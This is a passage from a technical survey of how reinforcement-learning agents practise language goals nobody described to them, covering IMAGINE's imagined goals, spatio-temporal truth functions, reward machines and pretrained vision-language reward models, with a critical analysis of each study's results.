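| Modular | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.10 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Flat | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.66 |

An agent that failed every "flower" goal could reach at most 0.875, so 0.76 is close to that maximum. Most of the gain probably comes from growing plants. If the modular policy succeeds on 95% of attempts in the colour, "animal" and "fly" categories and fails every "flower" goal, its success on plant goals must have risen from about 48% to 85%.

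Both policies learned from the modular classifier, so the classifier's errors can't explain why only the modular policy improved. The flat policy also succeeded in only 40% of attempts at described goals, compared with 95% for the modular policy. A policy that often fails to grow a lion will seldom grow a tree, so it will seldom receive the reward it could learn from. As with the two classifiers, a fair comparison would require first training the flat policy until it matched the modular one on described goals.

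Imagination also changes which scenes the agent encounters. When the agent chooses "grow red tree", the partner puts a red tree and some water in front of it. An agent without imagination never chooses this goal, so it sees a red tree with water only by chance. An early version of the study mentions a similar effect on described goals: agents that imagine goals choose "grow" goals more often, so they have supplies more often and get more chances to grow animals. The study has no condition in which the agent chooses imagined goals, and so receives the same scenes, but never trains its policy on those goals. Such a condition would help show how much the classifier contributes to the gain.

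Other experiments reduced the number of descriptions. In the first, the partner described only 10% of episodes, spread over the whole run. Agents that imagined goals then did about as well on held-out goals as agents without imagination that heard descriptions after every episode. When the partner instead described all of the first 10% of episodes and then stopped, the imagining agents did significantly better than those fully instructed agents. Colas and colleagues compare this to the way children need less attention as they grow up. The result also suggests that a classifier can learn enough early on for the agent to practice for a long time without further descriptions. Each condition had only five runs, so the first comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

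### Which imagined goals help

Colas and colleagues replaced the word-swapping method with four others to find out what makes imagined goals useful. The table compares success on held-out goals with that of agents that imagined no goals.

| Method | What the agent imagines | Coverage | Precision | Success on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swapping | The 136 sentences | 0.87 | 0.45 | Significantly higher |
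| Oracle | Only the held-out goals, including "flower" | 1 | 1 | About the same as with word swapping |
| Low coverage | A random half of the swapped sentences | 0.44 | 0.45 | Significantly higher |
| Low precision | The 56 held-out goals and random strings of words | 0.87 | 0.30 | No significant difference |
| Random | Only random strings of words | about 0 | about 0 | No significant difference |

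The random condition was a control for whether adding arbitrary goals improves the networks by making their training more varied. It had no significant effect, and neither did using random vectors in place of encoded sentences. To improve training, the imagined goals therefore have to mean something in the environment.

The effect of precision is hard to explain. Raising it from 0.45 to 1 brought no clear benefit, but lowering it to 0.30 removed the significant gain. Lost practice time is probably not the reason. The oracle's list of goals is less than half as long as the standard one, so the agent could practise each held-out goal about twice as often, but it did no better. The figures imply that the low-precision list has about 187 goals, which cuts practice on each held-out goal by only about a quarter.

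The kind of failed goal may matter more than the number. "Grow red lamp" resembles a real goal, and a classifier that checks for a change in size will consistently reject it. A random string such as "top grow any" may be classified arbitrarily, which would add false rewards. But agents that imagined only random strings were not significantly worse than agents that imagined nothing, so any such harm must be limited. It is also possible that the low-precision agents did benefit, but too little for ten runs to detect. Comparing the low-precision and standard conditions directly would be more informative than comparing each with the baseline.

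The low-coverage condition tests whether practicing imagined goals helps the agent with goals it has never imagined. On plant goals, Colas and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the goals these agents had imagined and those they had not. The agents did significantly better on both than agents that did not imagine goals. Practicing one plant goal, such as growing a red cactus, evidently helps the agent with others, such as growing a blue one.

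This spread is less surprising given which goals were missing. Each plant goal is "any" or a colour followed by one of 11 words, such as "cactus" or "plant". Removing half of the goals at random would, on average, remove all four versions of fewer than one of these words, so the agents had practised growing nearly every type of plant under some other sentence. Removing every sentence about cacti, including those with "plant" and "living_thing" when only a cactus is present, would better test whether the policy had learned that plants in general need water.

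Success rates also leave out some of the effects of imagination on exploration. Colas and colleagues counted how often the agent brought about certain events in its last 600 episodes, whether or not it was trying to. One group of events was bringing supplies to objects that can't grow, such as furniture. Agents using the other methods did this more often than agents without imagination, but the oracle agents did not, because their lists contained no impossible goals. This behaviour achieves nothing in Playground, but in an environment with undiscovered effects, the agent might find them by attempting goals that seem impossible.

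### When the classifier is wrong

The effect of a false acceptance depends on how easily the agent can cause it. Suppose the classifier ignores colour and accepts "grow red tree" for any tree that has grown. The partner always provides a red tree for this goal, and the scene will rarely contain a tree of another colour, so the error has little effect. Now suppose the classifier accepts "grow red tree" whenever the hand is holding the tree. Grasping a tree takes fewer steps than watering it, so the policy will probably learn to grasp it and stop there. The two classifiers might still have similar F1 scores on recorded states.

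Hindsight replay can make false acceptances more common in training than among the classifier's verdicts overall. Suppose that four of the 327 goals are true of a recorded state, and that the classifier accepts all four but wrongly accepts 1% of the others. A sample of 40 candidates then contains, on average, 0.49 correct acceptances and 0.40 false ones. The agent prefers accepted goals, and about 45% of those available to it would be wrong, even though the classifier judges about 99% of goals correctly. These numbers are invented, but the problem grows with the number of imagined goals, because most of them are false in any given state.

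False rejections could instead make the policy worse at goals it already achieves. A policy that already grasps red trees 95% of the time has little to gain from practising. If the classifier never accepted "grasp red tree", the critic would learn that no action leads to a reward for this goal, and the policy might become less reliable at it. The overall rise from 0.51 to 0.76 suggests that this did not happen often, though it could still have happened for a few goals.

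Further training can correct some of the classifier's errors. When the hand holds a red tree that has not grown, the partner does not say "grow any red thing". If the agent knows that goal, it records a negative example, and learning from this example may also lead the classifier to reject "grow red tree". Because the agent recomputes its rewards, the correction also applies to old experience. Such corrections may help explain why agents that started imagining goals after only 6,000 episodes benefited, even though the classifier transferred well only after about 25,000.

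Colas and colleagues do not report whether runs with better classifiers gained more from imagination. The two might well be related, since the classifier's F1 on held-out goals varied widely between runs in their separate test. Checking this would require runs that train both networks, with measurements of each classifier's precision and recall on plant goals just before imagination starts, and of the policy's success on the same goals before and after practice. A strong correlation would support the claim that the classifier's transfer drives the improvement. If there were no strong correlation, the scenes that the partner arranges would become a more likely explanation.

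### Filtering goals by agreement

The agent could avoid some bad rewards by dropping imagined goals that its classifier cannot classify reliably. Colas and colleagues suggest training several classifiers and comparing their outputs on the same recorded trajectories. The classifiers should agree about a sentence whose meaning follows from known goals, but they may disagree about a meaningless one because their outputs have no common basis. The agent would then practise only the goals on which they agree. Colas and colleagues have not tested this idea.

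Counting how often the classifiers' outputs match would overstate their agreement, because most goals are unmet in most states. If two classifiers each accept 1% of states but never the same ones, they still agree on 98% of states. It would be better to take the states that at least one classifier accepts and calculate the share that all of them accept, which is zero in this example.

Even then, the filter would not separate achievable goals from impossible ones. Good classifiers would all reject "grow red lamp" in every state, so the measure could not be calculated. The agent could discard every goal that no classifier ever accepts, but this would also discard achievable goals that it has not yet reached by accident. If no plant had grown yet, this rule would remove "grow any plant", the kind of goal that practice helps with most.

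The classifiers can also agree and be wrong. If they share an architecture and were trained on the same descriptions, they could all learn to apply "grow" only to animals and misclassify every plant that grows. Varying the architecture or leaving different described goals out of each classifier's training data would make shared errors less likely. The agent could also use disagreement more selectively, by keeping the goal but ignoring the steps on which the classifiers disagree. In either case, it would have to train several classifiers and run them all during replay.

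Filtering imagined goals seems to make little difference in Playground. The oracle already filters perfectly, and its agents had about the same success on held-out goals as agents with the unfiltered list. Colas and colleagues expect a good filter to make imagination drastically more efficient, but filtering is more likely to matter in a richer language, where swapping words would produce a much larger share of nonsense.

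They also suggest choosing goals by learning progress, favouring those at which the agent is currently improving. This would let the agent drop "grow red lamp" after enough failed attempts without ruling it out in advance. But the agent would have to measure its progress with the same classifier that provides its rewards. If the classifier accepted any held tree for "grow red tree", the agent would appear to improve quickly at that goal as it learned to grasp trees, and would practise it even more.

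## Goals about pairs of objects and about time

Every goal in Playground concerns the hand or a single object, and the classifier can evaluate it by comparing the current state with the start of the episode. A partner could also describe how objects related to each other, or what happened halfway through the episode. An agent that composed new goals from such descriptions would need a classifier that can evaluate both.

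### Why one object at a time is not enough

Suppose the goal is "grasp the thing left of the dog" and the hand holds a lamp that started at a horizontal position of 0.2. The agent has achieved the goal if the dog stands at 0.6, but not if it stands at −0.4. IMAGINE's scoring network receives the same numbers for the lamp in both scenes, so it gives the lamp the same score. When it scores the dog, it receives the dog's position but no information about the lamp. The OR can't make up for this, because it receives only the scores.

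The network does have a partial shortcut, because every object's input includes the hand's position and the state of its gripper. A gripper closed to the left of the dog suggests that the hand has grasped something there. This inference would be wrong if the gripper had closed on nothing. It would also be wrong if the hand had carried the lamp over from the dog's other side, because only the object's initial position counts in the version of these goals that Karch and colleagues tested. They give no score for the one-object network on such goals, so it is unclear how well the shortcut would work.

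### One module for each pair

Their repair is to apply the scoring network to pairs of objects. Each module, or copy of the network, receives the features of the hand and of two objects, and an OR again combines the scores:

R(s, g) = OR over all pairs {i, j} of f(s_ij ⊙ α_g)

Here s_ij contains the features of the hand and of objects i and j. It includes how far each object has moved since the start, so the network can compute the starting positions of the lamp and the dog.

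A scene with N objects has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which gives six modules for four objects. The number of groups of k objects is N! / (k!(N − k)!).

| Objects in the scene | Single objects | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |

If the modules share their weights, as in the one-object network, extra modules add computation and opportunities for error but no parameters. If each module has an independent 1% chance of error, a scene with ten objects would produce a false "reached" about 10% of the time with one module per object, 36% with one per pair, and 70% with one per group of three.

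Larger groups also reduce the benefit of sharing. In a scene with three objects, a module for groups of three would receive all 240 numbers, as the flat network does, while a pair module receives 162. The pair module also has to learn "left of" twice, because the dog may be the first or the second object in its input. Running the network on both orders would avoid this but double the number of modules, to 12 for four objects.

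Karch and colleagues tested the design on "grasp" goals about one or two objects. The two-object goals combine "left_of", "right_of", "above" or "below" with a colour, an object type or a category. The printed grammar allows 160 of these two-object sentences.

| Goals | F1 on described goals | F1 on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Two objects | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |

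The score of 0.92 on described goals shows that the network can learn relations between objects. The score of 0.97 on held-out goals is much weaker evidence of transfer, because Karch and colleagues held out only two of the two-object goals, "grasp any left_of blue thing" and "grasp any right_of dog thing". They say this is why the held-out score is higher.

The two goals are also easy. Every word in them occurs in many described goals, and whenever the hand has grasped something to the right of a dog, "grasp any right_of animal thing" is also true. If colours and positions are random, the "blue" goal is true in about 30% of the states where the hand holds one of three objects, and F1 tends to be higher for common goals. A harder test would withhold "left_of" with every animal, or one of the four relations with most of its reference objects. Karch and colleagues did not train a policy on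 two-object goals.

### Judging a description of a whole episode

A classifier that receives only the initial and current states can't detect that the hand picked up a cat and put it back in the same place. Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a "truth function" in *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*. It takes a sentence and the whole record of an episode, and outputs the probability that the sentence is true of that episode.

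Their environment, Temporal Playground, has the same 32 object types and the same features as Playground, but animals can move by themselves. An episode lasts 30 steps. The grammar has 53 words and yields 2,672 descriptions of four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | "grasp red cat" | 152 |
| Spatial | "grasp thing left of cat", "grasp thing right most" | 156 |
| Temporal | "shake bush", "was grasp red chameleon" | 648 |
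| Spatio-temporal | "grasp thing was bottom of table" | 1,716 |

"Was" means that something was true earlier and no longer is. For example, "was grasp red chameleon" is true if the hand held a red chameleon at some earlier step and does not hold one at the end. When "was" comes before a relation, it applies to that relation instead, so "grasp thing was bottom of table" describes a held object that used to be below the table but no longer is.

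A scripted bot collected 56,837 episodes, with at least 50 for each description. In grasping scenarios, it let go of the object half the time so that both tenses occurred. The networks trained on pairs of an episode and a sentence, and 10% of the pairs for each description were true. Using a bot removes the need for an already competent agent, but it also means that no agent has yet learned from this truth function.

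### Three orders of combining the record

All of the main networks are Transformers, in which every item of the input can draw information from every other item through learned attention weights. The items are the features of the hand and each object at each step, plus the words of the sentence. With three objects, 30 steps and eight words, that makes 128 items. Karch and colleagues compared three ways of reducing them to one verdict:

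- **Unstructured:** The network processes all the items together.
- **Space first:** At each step, the network merges the hand, the objects and the words into one vector. It then combines the 30 vectors.
- **Time first:** For the hand and for each object, the network merges the 30 steps and the words into one vector. It then combines the four vectors.

Each network also has a variant that first compresses the sentence into a single vector, much as IMAGINE's language encoder does. The baselines are two LSTM networks. One processes the whole scene as a single list, and the other processes each object's record separately.

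The first experiment withheld a random 15% of the sentences of each kind. The unstructured and time-first networks had average F1 scores of 1.00 on basic sentences, 0.96 on spatial ones, 0.96 on temporal ones and 0.89 on spatio-temporal ones. On spatio-temporal sentences, the space-first networks scored 0.75, lower than the LSTMs' 0.80.

This is a mild test, because 85% of the sentences remain in training. The networks did only slightly better on familiar sentences in new episodes, so most of their errors came from difficult concepts rather than unfamiliar sentences. The scores may also be a little too high, since Karch and colleagues chose each network's settings by its F1 on randomly withheld sentences.

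### Keeping objects separate

The space-first and time-first networks make a clean comparison because they use the same operations in the opposite order, and their versions without sentence compression have the same number of layers and 3.5 million parameters each. The space-first network combines all the objects into one vector before following any of them through time. Karch and colleagues suggest that this loses track of which features belong to which object. The unstructured network never merges the objects this way, and it did well with only 1.3 million parameters.

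One of the LSTM baselines also reads each object's record separately but performs much worse than the better Transformers, so keeping objects separate is not enough. That baseline has no attention between words and objects, and it combines its summaries only at the end. Attention also removes the need to decide in advance how many objects a goal involves, because successive layers can relate any number of items. But all the scenes had three objects, so nobody has tested these networks with more.

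### Which new combinations transferred

A second experiment withheld particular combinations of words, always from a single training set.

| Withheld | Still in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "red cat", "blue door", "green cactus" | the same words in other pairs | Solved by the unstructured and time-first networks |
| "grow" with any plant | "grow" with animals, other predicates with plants | Solved by the same networks |
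| "right of" | "right most", "left of", "top of", "bottom of" | Much lower scores, which compressing the sentence reduced by a further 0.14 to 0.20 |
| "was left of" | "left of", some other past relations | Much lower scores, which compression reduced further in the two better networks |
| "was grasp" | "grasp", "was grow", "was shake" | Close to 0, but compression added 0.45 to 0.71 |

The combinations that transferred resemble IMAGINE's colour and plant goals. In both cases, training still includes sentences such as "grow red thing" that describe the withheld events.

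The relations lack this help. The network has to infer that "right of" is to "right most" as "left of" is to "left most", without any training sentence that uses "right of". All five tests shared one training set, so removing "right of" also removed "was right of". That left "top of" and "bottom of" as the only past relations between two objects in training, which makes the "was left of" test harder than its name suggests. Scores on the last three tests also varied widely between training runs.

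The failure on "was grasp" is the most informative because it has a simple explanation. Karch and colleagues think that the networks learned to link the word "grasp" directly to the feature recording that the hand holds an object, and that "was" did not affect this link. A network that ignores "was" accepts an episode only when the hand holds the chameleon at the end, and in those episodes "was grasp red chameleon" is false. It therefore misses every true case, and its F1 is 0. A policy trained on its outputs would learn to keep holding the chameleon.

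Compressing the sentence forces the network to combine "was" and "grasp" before it relates either word to the objects, which may be why it helped here. But compression hurt performance on "right of", where the network had to reuse "right" from another expression. Neither version is better for new combinations in general. The compressed versions were also harder to train, and some of the larger ones rejected every sentence when the learning rate was high.

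To check whether the networks were merely detecting familiar words, Karch and colleagues tested them on false descriptions of episodes that did contain the object or the action mentioned. F1 fell by less than 5%, which makes simple word detection unlikely where the scores were high, but not for "was grasp". They suggest that their truth functions are good enough to provide rewards for a policy. That seems plausible for the combinations that transferred, but an agent that imagined "was grasp" goals could be rewarded for doing the opposite of what the sentence means.

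### Combining propositions by rule

A network arguably shouldn't have to learn the meaning of "was", because a programmer could write it down in one line. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen et al., 2025) has a network learn only basic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the current state, such as "the red box is lifted". Fixed rules then combine these propositions into tasks.

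The rules take the form of a reward machine, a set of internal states connected by transitions, each with a logical condition and a reward. For the task "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", the machine moves from its first state to its second when the propositions "red" and "triangle" are both true. It leaves the second state when "green" and "triangle" are both true, and so on. The last transition gives a reward of 1. The internal state records how much of the task the agent has completed, so there is no need to evaluate the whole episode at once.

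Learning and use proceed as follows:

1. A network trains on recorded states labelled with the truth of every proposition.
2. A person writes a new task as a reward machine.
3. After each of the agent's actions, the network judges the propositions, and the machine follows the matching transition and issues its reward.
4. The agent trains its policy on these rewards, without receiving the true ones.

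Li and colleagues tested this in two environments. GeoGrid is an eight-by-eight grid with six coloured circles and triangles. Its five propositions, one for each of three colours and two shapes, describe the object in the agent's cell. The data are 5,000 trajectories of 100 random actions. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot gripper with three boxes and two drawers. Its 11 propositions describe which drawers are open, which boxes the gripper has lifted and which box is in which drawer. The experimenters collected 350 trajectories by controlling the robot themselves, and they never deliberately handled more than one box in a trajectory.

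The table gives the average total reward, measured by the true rules. The comparison model is a network that learned to predict the rewards for these tasks directly from the same recordings. "Shaping" means extra reward for progress towards a goal.

| Task | Best trajectory in the data | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Without shaping | Direct reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the red, green and blue triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
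| Repeat that circuit | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Visit all six objects in a set order of colours | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Visit each colour in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Lift and hold the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order, which never happens in the data. The direct reward model mostly predicted rewards near zero in GeoGrid, where successes were rare in its training data. In DrawerWorld, it predicted large rewards for behaviour that earned almost no reward.

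Li and colleagues conclude that approaches without composition fail. The reward model's results support this when the data contain few or no examples of the complete task. Their other baselines, which imitate recorded actions, provide much weaker evidence. In GeoGrid, those actions are random, and the network trained to imitate them given a formula for the task scored 0.04, 0.03, 0 and −0.84 on the four tasks, almost the same as the average trajectory in the data. None of the baselines is a classifier trained on thousands of different temporal sentences, like the Transformers above, so the results don't show that learned composition would fail here.

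### Estimating progress

Random movement almost never lifts a box, so without shaping the agent would almost never get a reward from the reward machine. For each proposition and its negation, a network therefore learns from the recordings to estimate how soon the agent could make it true. This gives 10 estimates in GeoGrid and 22 in DrawerWorld, each close to 1 when the agent could soon succeed. For "A or B", the agent uses the larger of the two estimates, and for "A and B" the smaller.

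These rules are approximations. Suppose the agent is two steps from a red circle, three steps from a green triangle and ten steps from the only red triangle. GeoGrid uses a discount of 0.97 per step, so the estimates for "red" and "triangle" are about 0.94 and 0.91, and the estimate for "red and triangle" is 0.91. The correct value is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. Li and colleagues show that if the basic estimates are correct, the rule for "and" always overestimates and the rule for "or" always underestimates.

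In theory, shaping of this kind changes how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. Li and colleagues chose a variant that loses some of the theoretical guarantees because it worked better in practice. Even so, errors in the shaping are less serious than errors about the propositions, which change what counts as success.

### Learned and rule-based composition compared

| | Transformer truth function | Ground-Compose-Reinforce |
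|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Separate objects with clean features | The list of propositions and the rules for combining them |
| Labels | Many true and false sentences about whole episodes | The truth of every proposition at every step |
| New goal | A new sentence | A new reward machine over the same propositions |
| Typical failure | The network misreads a new combination of words | The network misjudges a proposition, or the machine doesn't express the intended task |

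The rules give a new combination the right meaning by construction. A reward machine for "was grasp red chameleon" would be satisfied once the hand had held the chameleon and then let go. The same pattern would work for any other proposition, without any examples of the past tense.

This guarantee covers only combinations of propositions. "The red box is lifted" is a single proposition in DrawerWorld, and the rules don't connect it to the same proposition about the blue box. Adding a fourth box would require three new propositions, one for being lifted and one for each drawer, each with new labels. IMAGINE's classifier, by contrast, can apply what it learns about one object to another. Li and colleagues mention formal languages with objects and relations as a possible extension.

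"Red and triangle" works in GeoGrid because both propositions describe the object in the agent's cell. If they meant only that the scene contained something red and a triangle, a red circle and a green triangle would satisfy the rule. Whoever chooses the propositions therefore has to ensure in advance that they describe the same object, which IMAGINE's network does by scoring each object separately.

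The saving in data is also smaller than it looks from the number of trajectories. GeoGrid's 5,000 trajectories contain about half a million steps, each with five labels, so the network learns from roughly 2.5 million truth values. Li and colleagues generated these labels with a hand-written function, although they note that people could supply them. In IMAGINE, by contrast, the partner only has to describe the end of each episode.

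Rules can also make small errors permanent. Suppose a network wrongly reports that the gripper has lifted a box in 1% of steps, with independent errors. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one false report is 63%, and a single one would permanently advance a reward machine whose next transition depends on that proposition. A Transformer that classifies the whole episode could in principle discount a single odd step. However, a person can inspect the reward machine's transitions to see which proposition triggered the reward, which is much harder with a network that gives a single output for the whole episode.

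Writing the reward machine can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues asked two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o and o3, to translate English descriptions of the four GeoGrid tasks into reward machines, with five attempts at each. o3 was right every time. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but failed all five attempts at translating the fourth, visiting six objects in order, each time because of one wrong transition. Li and colleagues' own machine for that task has 10 states and 18 transitions. An agent that composed its own goals could avoid translation by combining propositions directly, but it would still produce impossible goals, such as an object that is both red and green.

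Experimenters could make a direct comparison in Temporal Playground by training a network to judge present-tense sentences such as "grasp red chameleon" at every step and applying "was" by rule. If the network judged the present tense well, the "was grasp" goals should stop failing. "Red cat" would still test what the network had learned, because the rule for "was" does not combine a colour with an object.

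## Pretrained vision and language models as judges of undescribed goals

IMAGINE's classifier starts with random weights, learns every word from the partner's sentences and receives a scene that engineers have already divided into objects. A classifier can instead start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from large amounts of text, images or both. Such a model may represent what a flower is before the partner says anything, which would remove the cause of IMAGINE's "flower" failure. But it usually receives whole images, so it has to work out which colour belongs to which object.

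Most of these classifiers come from robotics, where they are known as reward models or success detectors. They usually still need reward training, which uses examples that show whether an attempt reached its goal or how far it got. Here, a goal is held out if it is absent from the reward training, even if the pretraining covered it.

### New words for familiar tasks

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier that outputs the probability that the change between two camera images fulfils an instruction. The first image is from the start of an episode and the second is from later in it. A pretrained language model, distilBERT, turns the instruction into 768 numbers, and its weights stay fixed during training.

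As in IMAGINE, the training examples come from descriptions of what happened. If an episode is labeled "open the left drawer", its first and last images form a positive example for that instruction. Negative examples pair the instruction with images from an episode with a different label, or with the same two images in reverse order. Negatives from other episodes are less reliable than those IMAGINE infers when its partner doesn't mention a goal, because each label names only one thing that happened, and two different labels may describe the same event.

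For the held-out test, a simulated robot made random movements at a table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. A program labelled the resulting 50,000 episodes with 2,311 instructions. Nair and colleagues then reworded the instructions for six familiar tasks. The robot chose its actions by predicting future images and scoring them with the classifier, so the figures are success rates for the whole system.

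| Instruction | With the pretrained language model | Same architecture trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' own wording | 46% | 21% |

With a new verb and a new noun, the pretrained version kept 84% of its original success rate, while the version trained from scratch kept 43%. This supports the idea that pretraining helps with words absent from the descriptions. The row for new nouns doesn't support it, because the version trained from scratch lost only one percentage point there. The verb and direction are probably enough to tell most of the six tasks apart, so a classifier could ignore an unfamiliar noun and still do well.

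The test is also easier than IMAGINE's "flower" goals. Every new word replaced a familiar one with a similar meaning, such as "rotate" for "turn", and the robot's recordings already covered the tasks. The test did not use the crowd-sourced descriptions. Nair and colleagues collected 6,000 of those for a real robot, which they tested mostly on familiar instructions. When they used longer wordings for two tasks, the robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts at one and five of ten at the other, compared with nine and five with the familiar wordings.

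### Success as a question about a video

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) built their detector on Flamingo, a pretrained vision-language model that takes images and text as input and produces text. The detector receives eight frames of video and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and answers yes or no. They trained Flamingo's vision layers further but left its language layers unchanged.

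The largest training set had about 547,000 recordings from a simulated house, and human raters had marked whether and when the agent succeeded in each. Du and colleagues tested the detector on tasks outside its reward training. They give the example of judging "arrange objects in a circle" after training on "arrange objects in a row". Recognizing synonyms is not enough here, because the successful result looks different. In separate tests with a real robot, the tasks stayed the same but the camera moved or extra objects appeared.

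The detector outperformed models designed for each setting under both kinds of change. It had more difficulty with new videos of people's everyday activities. In the simulated house, Du and colleagues count an episode as successful if the detector accepts any of its clips. As with IMAGINE's OR over objects, a single false acceptance can make a failure count as a success, and this is more likely in longer episodes.

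Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) removed reward training in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*. Their agent acts in a text-based world, and a language model takes over most of the partner's work. It describes what the agent has achieved, suggests new goals and judges from a text record whether the agent has reached them. This largely removes the distinction between described and undescribed goals, because the model can produce a description or a verdict for any sentence. But if the model gets a goal's meaning wrong, its descriptions may repeat the error and so fail to correct its verdicts.

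### Progress scores for new tasks

Recent reward models often estimate how far a task has progressed instead of only classifying it as a success or failure. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a model's progress scores learned nearly as well as those trained on the true rewards, but policies trained on a model's success-or-failure labels did significantly worse.

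*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a progress model on 20 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five demonstrations of each. Two pretrained encoders, DINOv2 for images and MiniLM for sentences, stay fixed, and a small transformer learns to combine their outputs. In a demonstration of T frames, the target score at frame t is t/T. If the video doesn't match the instruction, the target is 0 at every frame.

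The demonstrations contain no failures, so Zhang and colleagues create some by playing part of a video backwards. A ten-frame video might run to frame six and then return to frame four, so its target rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.4. If the robot was picking up a cup, it then appears to drop it. They also add about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data from many laboratories.

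They tested the model on 17 Meta-World tasks that look like the training tasks but need new movements, such as closing a door instead of opening it. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Reward training | Order of frames in successful videos | Order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World and Open X-Embodiment | 0.79 | 0.82 |
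| Meta-World only | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Open X-Embodiment only | 0.77 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the model had no Meta-World demonstrations. It followed the progress of successful videos almost as well as it did with them but could barely rank failures below successes, so the choice of test matters. An agent practising an imagined goal needs the second ability, since most of its early attempts will fail.

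Policies trained with the full model reached a success rate of 79% on eight new tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results. The agents also received a bonus from an outside success signal, but agents that had only this bonus almost never succeeded, so the progress scores clearly helped. Zhang and colleagues note that a threshold on the scores couldn't replace the signal, because the range of scores varies between new tasks. A score of 0.7 might mean completion for one task and a near miss for another. ReWiND therefore guides practice on undescribed goals but doesn't determine when the agent has reached them.

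RoboReward comes closer to judging whether a goal was achieved. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to rate the outcome of an episode from video on a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (all requirements met). The training set has about 45,000 examples and the test set has 2,831, and no original task description appears in both.

The larger of their two models was off by 0.665 points on average, down from 0.892 before reward training. GPT-5 mini, the best of the 20 other models compared, was off by 0.691. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 points if all five ratings were equally common. The comparison covers models available around the end of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

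The results behind these averages varied widely across the 23 sources of test data. Reward training reduced the error on 19 of them, but raised it from 0.70 to 1.20 on a set of household tasks and from 1.09 to 1.39 on towel tasks for a two-armed robot. So for some new tasks, the pretrained model judged better before Lee and colleagues trained it to judge robots.

Their split withholds whole sentences, not particular words, objects or actions. "Pick up the red block" could be in the training set and "pick up the blue block" in the test set, as in the easier tests on Playground.

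Most of the original recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create negative examples. They cut successful videos short, and they used language models to write instructions that a video fulfils only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets the lowest rating for "clean the pot on the stove", for instance. For the smaller model, the negatives made the difference between helpful and harmful reward training:

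| Reward training of the smaller model | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.032 |
| Human-rated attempts and successful demonstrations only | 1.450 |
| The same, with new instructions | 1.075 |
| The same, with new instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 |

The test set contains negatives made in the same two ways, which probably exaggerates their benefit.

Lee and colleagues also used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not part of the model's reward training. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, success rose to 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts. The reward training also included thousands of episodes in which the same type of arm moved objects and opened drawers and doors.

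Other recent reward models differ in what they hold out from training and where they get negative examples. *RoVer* (2025) trains its reward model in three simulated environments and tests it in a fourth. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trains a compact model to rank states from 24 Meta-World tasks and reports that it generalizes to new settings in simulation and on real robots. *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses no negative examples. Its model learns from successful demonstrations what change to expect next, then scores each actual change by how well it matches the expected one.

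### Which colour belongs to which object

A reward model that recognizes every word in a goal can still combine the words wrongly. Given the goal "grasp red tree", for example, it might accept a scene in which the agent holds a red cat beside a green tree. Assigning each property or role to the right object is called binding. IMAGINE's classifier doesn't have to learn much of this because it scores each object separately.

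Early vision-language models were poor at telling which object in an image plays which role in a caption. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words, and What to Do About It?* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested models on images paired with two captions that used the same words in different roles, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well an image and a sentence match, chose the correct caption only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Such models are trained mostly to tell an image's caption from unrelated ones, and they can usually do this by checking for the right words. Adding captions with rearranged words to the training data as negative examples improved the results.

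*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP as a reward model with no reward training. The reward is each camera image's similarity to a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", minus a penalty for similarity to the starting image. In a small test on five kinds of simulated task, the score rose from one stage of a task to the next in 72% of cases, compared with 67% for the best method that first turned images into captions. The test seems to have had six episodes. If each had three transitions between stages, the difference is 13 correct transitions versus 12, out of 18. The test doesn't check whether the score changes when two objects swap properties, so it could miss a binding error.

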